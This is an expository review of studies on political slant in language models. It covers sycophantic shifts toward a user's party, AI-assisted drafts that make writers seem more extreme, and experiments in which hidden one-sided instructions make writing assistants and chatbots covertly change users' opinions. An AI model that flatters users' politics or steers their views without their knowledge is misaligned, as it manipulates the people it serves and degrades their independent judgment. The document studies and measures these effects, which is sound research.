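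The conservative sentence is ambiguous, because a model could read it as a request to answer *as* a conservative Republican. If so, part of the shift comes from the model following an instruction. The models also seemed to assume a Democratic-leaning questioner by default. When asked which answer the unnamed questioner wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75 percent of the time.

Törnberg and Schimmel found that models that leaned further left by default moved further right for the conservative. *IssueBench* found that strong defaults were harder to overcome, but it measured where the texts ended up, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far the answers moved. On one test scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), Gemini 2.5 Flash moved from −1.31 to +0.50 and GPT-5 from −1.07 to +0.47. Gemini moved further mainly because it started further left. *IssueBench* also compared issues rather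 than models, and its prompts gave explicit instructions.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models the user's political identity, the user's opinion, both or neither, and had them comment on news events. Giving both generally shifted the comments by less than the sum of the two separate shifts. For example, if identity alone moved a model by 2 points and opinion alone by 4, both together might move it by 5.

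Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona in the system prompt. The persona changed the models' starting position but had little effect on how far the user's identity or opinion then shifted it. In that case, adding the persona's effect to the user's would be a reasonable approximation, so researchers have to test whether the two interact instead of assuming they do.

The effect seems much smaller in ordinary use. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a test with 160 American ChatGPT users just before the November 2026 midterms. Each asked the same election questions with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a very small shift. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in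 only 2 of 576 answers.

Those users were asking questions, not writing campaign material, and the results are preliminary. A campaign's account might contain months of partisan drafts and so produce a larger shift. Any slant from memory would come from the prompt, as would any slant from details that fundraising software inserts from a donor database.

### What counts as neutral

Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", and the tests above use different ones. *IssueBench* looks for a consistent stance on an issue. OpenAI objects to one-sided coverage only when the user hasn't requested it. Phan and colleagues define bias as inconsistency, so a model can take strong positions and still be unbiased if it treats both sides alike.

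A model that avoids every argument would look neutral in *IssueBench* but score badly for helpfulness in Phan and colleagues' evaluation. AI graders can also disagree about such answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked.

Consistency is also a debatable standard, because matched subjects may differ in ways that matter. Obama and Reagan have different records, and an accurate critic would not find the same number of faults in both. A judge that scores for symmetry could mistake a real difference between them for bias in the model.

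Another possible standard is the average voter. On 17 of 20 American issues, the models in *IssueBench* were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. In Sweden, all six models were nominally closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable. A model could match the public in one country and look partisan in another.

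Defenders of one-sided defaults reply that some questions have a right answer. Hardly anyone wants a balanced essay on racism, and Anthropic asks Claude to represent several perspectives only where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. This argument is strong for the crime and hate issues but weaker where voters disagree. On the death penalty, Democratic voters were almost evenly split, with opponents ahead by 4 percentage points, while opposition led support by 47 to 51 points in the models' texts. The voters were website volunteers and may not be typical, but consensus among them can't explain the models' default on this issue.

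The choice of standard affects how much slant a researcher attributes to the model. Suppose a user asks for an article about carbon emissions and the model argues for cutting them. The model has added a slant compared with an article that gives both sides equal space, but it may have added very little compared with one that follows the scientific evidence on warming. That evidence does not settle how fast to cut emissions or who should pay, so an article that presents a particular carbon tax as settled science would be slanted by either standard.

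## What writers accept from an AI draft

The slant tests scored unedited model text, so they don't show how much of the model's framing remains after someone, such as a campaign worker, edits the draft. Röttger and colleagues measured this in three studies in which 2,939 people in the United Kingdom wrote about politics with and without AI. They define a distortion as a systematic difference between how readers see a writer's AI-assisted text and the same writer's unaided text.

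### How the main study worked

In the main study, each of 1,501 writers received three political propositions from a pool of 100, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers then gave the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o, which wrote its own paragraph. Writers edited the AI's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, then chose whether they would use that paragraph or their own to explain their view to someone.

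Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities without being told that AI had written any of them. About ten readers rated each paragraph. The main comparison leaves out the 15.7 percent of cases in which the writer preferred their own version, since those AI drafts would probably never reach the public. The results hold when those cases are included.

Comparing writers with themselves rules out differences between people as an explanation, but the unaided paragraphs may be easy to improve on. Someone paid to write three paragraphs for a survey probably tries less hard than a fundraiser whose job depends on the email, so AI might improve a professional's writing less.

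### More confident and more extreme, but less angry

AI changed readers' impressions on all 29 qualities. The table shows some of those measured on a 100-point scale.

| Readers' impression | Average change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Fearful | −0.7 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
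| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also took the AI-assisted writers to be better educated and richer.

The gains in confidence and extremity come closest to showing exaggeration, but they don't prove it, because the study did not check whether a writer's reasons supported the stronger wording. If someone with a firm view writes hesitantly, the AI's version could also reflect what they think better than their own paragraph does. Röttger and colleagues tested this by comparing readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI made the readers' impressions less accurate.

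The small drop in fear is little evidence about fear appeals, because readers judged how much fear the writer expressed, and a writer can threaten readers without sounding afraid. "Families will die waiting" could sound calm and very confident. Impressions of emotion can also differ from word counts. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, models that revised student essays added words linked to negative emotions, yet the AI-assisted writers here seemed less angry.

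AI raised confidence ratings most for hesitant writers. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for confidence (the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points, while those near the top (the 90th) gained only 2.6. Some of this gap is probably chance, because a paragraph with an unusually low score may have drawn harsh readers, and almost any second paragraph would then score higher. But AI also narrowed the overall spread of the ratings, from a standard deviation of 24.1 to 20.5. If the same is true of fundraising, AI would change a nervous volunteer's email more than an experienced fundraiser's.

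### What the models and the inputs contributed

To compare the models, Röttger and colleagues averaged the size of the changes across the 20 qualities on the 100-point scale, ignoring direction. The averages were 8.8 points for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT. All three models had a large and mostly shared effect, which shows up only when their text is compared with the writers' own paragraphs.

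However, on 18 of the 20 qualities, at least two of the three models differed by more than chance would explain. They never shifted readers' impressions in opposite directions to a statistically significant degree, so switching between them would have changed the strength of a distortion but probably not its direction.

What the writer gave the model made much more difference.

| What the model received | Average distortion |
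|---|---|
| Rating only | 10.5 points |
| Bullet points | 10.2 points |
| Full paragraph, with a request to "improve" it | 6.0 points |
| Full paragraph, with a request to "rewrite" it | 4.8 points |

Giving the model a full paragraph to rewrite, instead of only a rating, cut the distortion by more than half, so much of the distortion comes from what the model adds when the writer leaves gaps. The model had everything the writer had written, so the remaining 4.8 points come from how it rewrites rather than from missing content. The material was the same for "improve" and "rewrite", so the gap between them is the effect of the instruction. "Improve" can be read as a request for a stronger case.

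Bullet points helped surprisingly little. They supply the writer's reasons but none of the writer's prose, and many of the 20 qualities, such as clarity, depend on prose. Bullet points also distorted extremity more than any other input did, possibly because they leave out how strongly the writer agrees. A rating of 60 shows that the writer is only mildly in favour, but two reasons in favour could come from someone at 60 or at 95, and the model may write as if the writer were at 95.

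The notes for the hospital email were much like those bullet points. If they included the longer drive and the closure date but not how worried the campaign was, the level of alarm was left to the model. The framing would then come partly from the model's default and partly from a gap in the prompt.

### Why writers left the drafts alone

Writers edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, and most of the edits were small. The median similarity between a draft and its edited version was 0.96, where 1 means identical.

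Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63 percent of cases and had no preference in about 21 percent. Convenience doesn't explain this well, because they had already written their own paragraph. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better.

Yet writers objected in principle to some of what the AI had done. On average, they rated the acceptability of AI making their writing seem clearer at 80.8 out of 100, but rated AI making their political views seem more extreme at only 35.0. Either they did not notice that their views had been made to seem more extreme, or they put up with it for the sake of clearer writing.

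Röttger and colleagues tested warnings in a second study with 669 new writers. A pop-up told some of them that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, and they had to dismiss it before editing and again before choosing a version. Others saw a warning about welcome changes, a warning about both kinds of change, or no warning. None of the warnings had a reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they preferred. Each group had fewer than 200 writers, so the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points.

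The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers accept these drafts. But a writer who has been given a general warning may still not know whether a particular paragraph is distorted. A campaign worker can know that AI tends to exaggerate and still read "will die waiting" as a fair summary of the notes. Showing writers how readers had rated their two versions would test more directly whether ignorance is the reason.

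People may reject more flawed AI suggestions when they have to explain their decisions than when they are only warned that AI can make mistakes. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave university students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited invented references. Every student saw a note that AI can make mistakes. Students who only had to click "accept" or "reject" accepted 65 percent of the flawed suggestions, while those who also had to write a short reason for each decision accepted 41 percent. The two groups accepted good suggestions about equally often (86 percent for students who wrote reasons and 81 percent for the others).

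Many of the written reasons were thin, such as "worth adding", and students still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. An invented reference is also easier to spot than a slightly overconfident sentence. Still, a fundraising tool could ask the worker which line in the notes supports "will die waiting", which would at least make the worker check the notes.

### Instructions and selection as remedies

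In a third study, Röttger and colleagues tried to reduce the extremity of the AI's drafts, using only bullet points as input. Without any intervention, AI made the 769 writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. Adding a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance reduced this to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .08).

This is weak evidence that models can't follow such an instruction. The effect may be real but small, and the prompt only partly contained what the model was asked to preserve, because bullet points show which side a writer is on but not always how firmly. The instruction might have a larger effect with a rating or a full paragraph in the prompt.

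Even with the full text, an instruction to preserve meaning doesn't remove every shift. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve social media posts that people had written on contested topics. They instructed the models in the system prompt to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Most of the models still moved posts in a consistent direction on most topics, even when the researchers counted only posts that stayed on their original side. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, pushed posts towards support on every topic tested except atheism. The experiment had no condition without the instruction, so it can't show how much the instruction helped.

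In the UK study, writers on either side could come across as more extreme. In the other, Gemma's edits tended to favour feminism, making posts in support of it more favourable and posts against it less hostile. A model could strengthen most arguments and still favour one side.

Choosing among drafts was the remedy that worked for Röttger and colleagues. They trained one model to predict how extreme readers would find a finished paragraph, and another to predict, from the bullet points, how extreme readers would find the writer's own paragraph. The AI then wrote ten candidates, and the software picked the one closest to the writer's predicted level, penalizing candidates more for being too extreme than for being too moderate. This cut the distortion by 54.6 percent, from 7.4 to 3.4 points.

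The writing models had not changed, so they could evidently produce milder paragraphs from the same bullet points. A selection step, which the operator of a writing tool controls, determined which version reached the writer. A campaign worker who generates twenty drafts and keeps the most striking one is also using selection, but for the opposite effect.

Writers liked the milder drafts less, preferring them to their own versions in 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent. Selecting for moderation also reduced the gains in confidence and clarity, which writers welcomed, by about 27 percent each. Paragraphs that seemed more extreme to readers also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52). The worker may choose "families will die waiting" over "families will face longer journeys" because it is a stronger sentence, even though the milder one may be closer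 to the campaign's notes. A company that sells writing tools therefore has little commercial reason to offer the milder draft first.

### Effects on trust and persuasion

Two further studies tested whether the distortions affect what readers do and believe. In the first, 802 readers each played four rounds of a game with real money. They received 20 pence and decided how much to give to the author of a paragraph. They were told that the gift would triple and that the author could return some of it. On average, they gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more than unaided writers. In the second, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than unaided ones.

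Both studies used pairs of paragraphs from the main study, half with very high distortion and half with very low.

| Advantage of AI-assisted text | Low distortion | High distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Money given to the author | +0.58p | +2.49p |
| Change in the reader's opinion | No significant difference | +2.87 points |

Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that distortion, rather than AI assistance as such, produces the extra trust and persuasion. But AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was poor, so the high-distortion pairs probably contain many weak human paragraphs. The AI text in those pairs may have seemed more trustworthy and persuasive because the human paragraph was weak. The distortion score also averages all 20 qualities, so the extra persuasion could come entirely from clearer and more informative writing rather than from extremity.

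*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) found no overall gain in trust from AI refinement. In the study, 214 people rated six real posts or AI-refined versions of them, and the refined posts scored only 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale. The AI mostly reformatted and lengthened finished posts, so these posts may resemble the low-distortion pairs, where AI gave little advantage.

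The average combines results that differed by model and by prompt. Readers trusted posts refined by a small Gemma model 0.184 points less than those refined by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trusted posts 0.233 points more when the prompt asked the AI to fit LinkedIn and add one new idea than when it simply asked the AI to refine the post. Joos and colleagues found no significant interaction between model and prompt, but with six posts they could easily have missed one. The extra idea clearly came from both the prompt and the model, since the user asked for an addition and the model made up its content. Readers couldn't know that the idea hadn't come from the author, and they trusted the post more.

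### More extreme or more neutral?

The finding that AI makes writers seem more extreme appears to contradict the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which heavy AI users wrote more neutral essays, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | UK opinion paragraphs | Essays on money |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 100 political propositions | Does money lead to happiness? |
| What the model received | The writer's rating, reasons or paragraph | Whatever the writer typed |
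| Comparison | The same writer with and without AI | Different people, some of whom chose to use AI heavily |
| Who judged the stance | Human readers, on a scale | An AI judge, sorting essays into for, against or neutral |

The second row gives the most plausible explanation, which is that a model strengthens a view it is given and hedges when it isn't given one. Writers in the UK study had to settle on a view first, and the model always received some version of it. An essay writer could paste in the question and ask for an essay, leaving the position to the model. GPT-4o-mini, the model in the essay experiment, often took a balanced position in *IssueBench*.

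The other rows could matter too, and the heavy AI users may already have held weaker views. The share of neutral texts and the average extremity can also rise together, for example if AI turns some mild paragraphs neutral and makes many others much stronger.

Evidence from Reddit fits the idea that AI amplifies the view it receives. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) studied millions of comments from before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, while toxicity and hostility fell. This resembles the UK pattern of more extreme but less angry writing. Comments that looked AI-assisted also leaned towards the position of the post they answered.

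This evidence is less direct than an experiment. Wang and colleagues had to use signs such as length and predictable wording to guess which comments involved AI. Hostility also fell among the comments they classed as human, so AI-written text can't account for the whole decline.

An experiment could test the explanation by having the same people request text on the same questions, sometimes stating their view and sometimes not. If the stated view matters, the texts should become more extreme when people state it and more neutral when they don't. Campaign requests usually make the view clear. For example, a request for a fundraising email about a hospital closure already implies which side the model should take.

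### Higher stakes, other countries and newer models

The UK paragraphs were not published under the writers' names, and writers faced no consequences for accepting a bad one. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may edit more carefully when their job or reputation is at risk. Writing skill may also matter. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of academics editing research abstracts, found that how people edited AI-written text depended on their writing expertise, while their familiarity with AI and trust in it made little difference.

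More editing would not necessarily remove the model's influence. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, until the drafts sounded like their own writing, with a minimum of two minutes on each. Editing moved the drafts towards the writers' own style, but by a software measure the results still resembled AI text more than the writers' unaided work. The writers felt that the edited drafts represented their style as well as their unaided work did. The experiment measured style rather than framing, and its stakes were low too, because participants used invented details.

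The UK results also may not carry over to other countries or to fundraising, where readers expect stronger appeals than in an opinion paragraph. The models date from 2025, and their successors may distort less or differently. The trust and persuasion studies took place in June 2026 but reused paragraphs from the previous summer, so they also tested text from the older models.

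## How AI suggestions change the writer's own view

If an AI's suggestions keep favouring one view, a writer may come to share that view while writing. Researchers call this effect latent persuasion. It doesn't require anyone to compose a message aimed at the writer, who may not notice any attempt to persuade them.

Latent persuasion makes framing harder to trace because the writer's changed opinions shape later prompts. Suppose the campaign worker first sees the hospital closure as a serious inconvenience. While the worker drafts a letter to the council, the writing tool keeps suggesting sentences about deaths, and the worker starts to think of the closure as deadly. The next day the worker asks for a fundraising email that "makes clear people will die". Comparing emails written with and without that instruction would correctly show that it produced the warning about deaths. But the worker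 might never have given the instruction without the earlier suggestions, so the model may be partly responsible for it.

The co-writing experiments below measured opinions after a single writing task. They did not record what people later asked an AI to write, so the last step in this example is an inference.

### The first experiment

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and tested the idea. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to answer a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. They could accept it word by word, request another or keep typing. The researchers configured the assistant to argue to half of these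 writers that social media is good for society, and to the other half that it is bad.

A separate group of 500 judges labelled the opinions in the finished posts. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28 percent of their sentences and bad in 38 percent. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

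The writers then took a survey. Among those who had written unaided, 35 percent said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant. The standardised effects were small, at 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Still, if 45 of every 100 people hold this view after using the assistant and only 35 would have held it otherwise, at least 10 of those 45 hold it because of the assistant, though we can't tell from the survey which 10.

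Laziness does not explain the results well. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and accepted 11.5 percent of sentences whole. The assistant changed the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds the most, but it also changed those of people who took four to six minutes.

Few writers noticed the bias. When the assistant agreed with them, 10 percent said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent when it disagreed.

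Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought beforehand, because people who have stated a view may feel committed to it. The assistant shifted even these answers, by 14 percent of a standard deviation. Random assignment should have made the groups' real earlier opinions about equal, so some participants had probably misremembered theirs. A campaign worker who says "I always thought people would die" may likewise be sincerely misremembering.

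### More issues, and a comparison with plain reading

The unaided writers in that experiment saw no AI arguments, so reading such arguments could have been enough to cause the shift. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, in one of two preregistered experiments that together included 2,582 people.

Dolan (2026) describes two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the tool.

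People who wrote with the tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The tool also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so writing alongside the suggestions seems to have an effect beyond that of reading the arguments. Timing may account for part of this difference, since people read the list before they started writing but saw suggestions throughout.

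The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent of tool users who accepted no suggested words. These people chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may differ from the unaided group, but that difference probably makes the shift look smaller. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted nothing here were probably already less keen on testing. They still moved towards the AI's position. An AI can therefore change what a writer thinks even when the text contains none of its wording.

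The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so it did not rely on their memory. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the issue. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the tool continued with an argument that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment. Opinions again moved towards the AI's position, while those of the unaided group did not change. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

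Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote that the AI's suggestions were biased, and told others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in participants' views. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci told Dolan that a warning might have to appear next to the biased suggestion to work.

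She also gave three possible explanations for the shift. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, or infer what they think from what they wrote. The AI's arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. The first two explanations require the writer to have written something biased, so they seem not to fit people who accepted no suggestions. They could still fit if the suggestions influenced the sentences those people wrote themselves.

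### How a suggestion supplies the idea

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for the influence of AI suggestions on writers' own views. They had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then interviewed them immediately afterwards while replaying the session on screen.

People usually start writing by searching their memory for something to say, but in these sessions a suggestion tended to appear before they had finished. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said. Participants then had to decide whether they agreed with the suggestion, which takes less effort than coming up with an idea. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

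Participants often reworded the suggestions they accepted and added examples from their own lives, which made the text more personal but usually kept the AI's main idea. One participant said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestions. Even rejected suggestions affected the writing, as two participants who disagreed with the assistant wrote arguments against points in its suggestions. Participants felt in control because they could refuse or change anything the assistant suggested, although they could not choose which ideas it suggested.

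The same could happen with the hospital email. A worker who meant to write about bus routes might see the suggestion "families will die waiting", reject it as too strong, and type "in an emergency, every minute counts". The worker wrote every word of that sentence and would probably say they had toned the email down. But the email now appeals to fear, because the suggestion turned the worker's attention from buses to emergencies.

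Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 social media experiment. Because the logs come from that experiment, they are not independent evidence that biased assistants change what people write, but they add detail about how it happens. The researchers sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it as writers who saw none. When the researchers counted only words that the writers had typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

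These figures probably overstate the effect of the suggestions, because the assistant continued what the writer had typed, and someone who began writing about addiction was more likely to receive suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives firmer evidence. Essays written with the critical assistant had more about addiction and bullying than unaided essays, and essays written with the favourable one had more about global connections. That comparison includes accepted AI text, though, so the claim that suggestions also influence which topics writers raise in their own sentences rests mainly on the interviews and the correlation.

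In the logs, writers with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner. Much of the time they saved on typing apparently went into reading and judging suggestions, which also fits the interviews.

### The researchers built in the bias

Researchers deliberately made the assistants in all these co-writing experiments one-sided. The experiments therefore show how a biased assistant can affect a writer's opinion, but they don't measure how biased ordinary writing tools are.

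Jakesch and colleagues needed two hidden instructions to make their 2023 assistant one-sided. They put the first before the writer's text, telling GPT-3 to explain why social media is good or bad. But when a writer argued strongly for the other side, the model's suggestions followed the writer, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both in place, 86 percent of full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side.

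Without that second instruction, the assistant would have agreed with the writer more often, and so might have strengthened existing opinions instead of changing them. The bias in these experiments also came from an instruction, not from GPT-3's default behavior. The closest real case is an operator that hides a one-sided instruction in its system prompt. If such a tool changed the campaign worker's mind, the operator and the model would both have partly shaped the worker's next request.

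The experiments could also understate the effect of a milder bias, because each participant used the assistant only once. People may use the same writing tool every day, and a popular tool could shift the views of millions of them in the same direction.

### Opinion changes from ordinary summaries

Evidence that a model's default framing can change opinions comes from people who read AI text without co-writing it. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote either with its default framing or with instructions to use a liberal or conservative one. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Readers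 then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

| Summary | Readers' average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Standardised effect compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries made opinions slightly more liberal than Wikipedia did, a shift about half as large as that from the deliberately liberal summaries. The prompt for the default summaries told GPT-4o to act as a historian and teacher, but GPT-4o also tended towards liberal framing without that role.

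The liberal instruction had the larger effect when compared with Wikipedia, but the conservative one did when compared with GPT-4o's default summaries. Relative to those summaries, the conservative instruction moved opinions by about 0.2 points and the liberal one by about 0.1 in the other direction. Wikipedia articles have their own framing, so the 0.14 measures the difference between two sources, not the distance from a neutral account. The effect of the default summaries was too small to detect separately among liberals, moderates or conservatives.

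UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32 percent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The researchers attribute this to the positive framing the models added.

Neither study involved writing. If the co-writing results hold more widely, a model's default slant might have a larger effect on someone who writes with it. No experiment described here has tested the effect of a default slant in co-writing.

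### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

A long field experiment gives reason to doubt that hidden bias changes opinions much in everyday use, though it tested chat rather than co-writing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for a month. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. At the end, some users of the unmodified chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

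Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Participants rarely saw the hidden arguments, because basic income came up in only about 3.4 percent of conversations and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy.

That obstacle hardly exists for a campaign worker, who writes about the hospital closure all day and invites suggestions about it each time. But low exposure only partly explains the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who received the arguments moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier chats offered more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, yet their opinions did not change more. A passing remark in a chat about something else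 may be easier to ignore than an autocomplete suggestion, because the suggestion appears in the middle of a sentence the writer is trying to finish.

Users also seemed to sense the hidden persuasion. They rated the chatbot slightly more biased than the unmodified version and were a little less willing to recommend it. A company that slanted its writing tool could lose recommendations in the same way, though most participants in the co-writing experiments saw nothing wrong with the suggestions.

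The co-writing experiments provide little evidence about how long a change of opinion lasts, but a side test in the same field experiment offers some. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either took a favourable view or gave a balanced one. The favourable chatbot moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. If opinions changed by co-writing fade at a similar rate, a suggestion made early in a campaign could still affect a worker's prompts weeks later.

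### What writers remember a week later

An obvious way to find out where a phrase came from is to ask the writer. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can answer. They gave 184 people problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and asked for five short ideas on each, then a sentence explaining each idea. Participants produced half of the ideas and half of the sentences with a chatbot, and the rest alone. About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea and the wording were their own or came with AI support.

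| Who supplied what | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own sentence | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI idea, own sentence | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own idea, AI sentence | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI idea, AI sentence | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the AI had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, participants did worse than chance because they usually claimed the idea as their own. Bhat and colleagues describe the same combination, in which writers put a suggested idea into their own words.

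People remembered the source of sentences better than the source of ideas, perhaps partly because they had the sentences in front of them. Many said they used clues such as tone and length. A campaign worker may therefore be more reliable about who wrote "will die waiting" than about whose idea it was.

Participants found it hardest to identify the source of an idea when the AI had supplied it and they had written the sentence themselves. They were right only 37.7 percent of the time but rated their confidence at 80 out of 100. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

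These rates give a rough idea of how much a writer's word is worth. Suppose a worker wrote the sentence about deaths, and before anyone asks, the idea is equally likely to have come from the worker or the AI. Someone whose own idea it was would say so 92.4 percent of the time. Someone who took it from the AI would still claim it about 62.3 percent of the time. If the worker claims the idea, the probability that it really was the worker's is

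92.4 ÷ (92.4 + 62.3) = 60 percent

That is only slightly better than the starting point of 50 percent. If the worker credits the AI instead, the probability that the idea came from the AI is

37.7 ÷ (37.7 + 7.6) = 83 percent

If writers are honest, one who credits the AI with an idea is more believable than one who claims it. But after a complaint, a worker has a reason to blame the software, which would make crediting the AI weaker evidence too.

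The rates may not carry over exactly to campaign work. Zindulka and colleagues chose problems unlikely to stir strong feelings, and people might better remember where an alarming line came from. Participants also switched between working alone and with the chatbot across 40 short items, which are easier to confuse than the parts of a single email. But a campaign worker may draft dozens of similar emails in a week, some from scratch and some from suggestions, and a reporter may ask about one much more than a week later. A record made at the time of writing would not depend on memory.

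## Explaining the framing of a single text

If the campaign kept the exact prompt for the hospital email and knows which model wrote it, a researcher can test whether the email would still have frightened readers if one part of the prompt had been missing. If only the finished email survives, this question is much harder and usually can't be answered from the text.

### Regenerating the email without the instruction

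The simplest test is to delete "make it urgent" from the prompt, leave the rest unchanged, and have the model write the email many times. In the invented table, model B used fear appeals in 70 percent of emails with that instruction and in 30 percent without it.

A fresh draft written without the instruction has a 70 percent chance of containing no fear appeal. That chance may be different for this email, because we know it did contain a fear appeal when the instruction was there. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) accounts for this with the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur.

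Imagine 100 random draws, each of which would produce one email with the instruction and another without it. With the instruction, 70 of the draws produce a fear appeal, and without it, 30 do. If the instruction never prevents a fear appeal, those 30 draws are all among the 70, and the instruction made the difference in the remaining 40. The probability of necessity is then

(70 − 30) ÷ 70 = 57 percent

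"Make it urgent" could sometimes prevent a fear appeal, though. The model might respond by stressing the donation deadline and leave out a warning about deaths that it would otherwise have written. The 30 draws and the 70 would then overlap less, and the instruction would have made the difference in more than 40 draws. If they didn't overlap at all, the probability of necessity would be 100 percent. So 57 percent is exact only under the assumption Tian and Pearl call "no prevention", and is otherwise a lower bound. The two rates alone can't narrow the range of 57 to 100 percent.

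For model A, the lower bound is (60 − 10) ÷ 60, or 83 percent. The instruction is more likely to have been necessary with this model because it seldom uses fear appeals without being told to.

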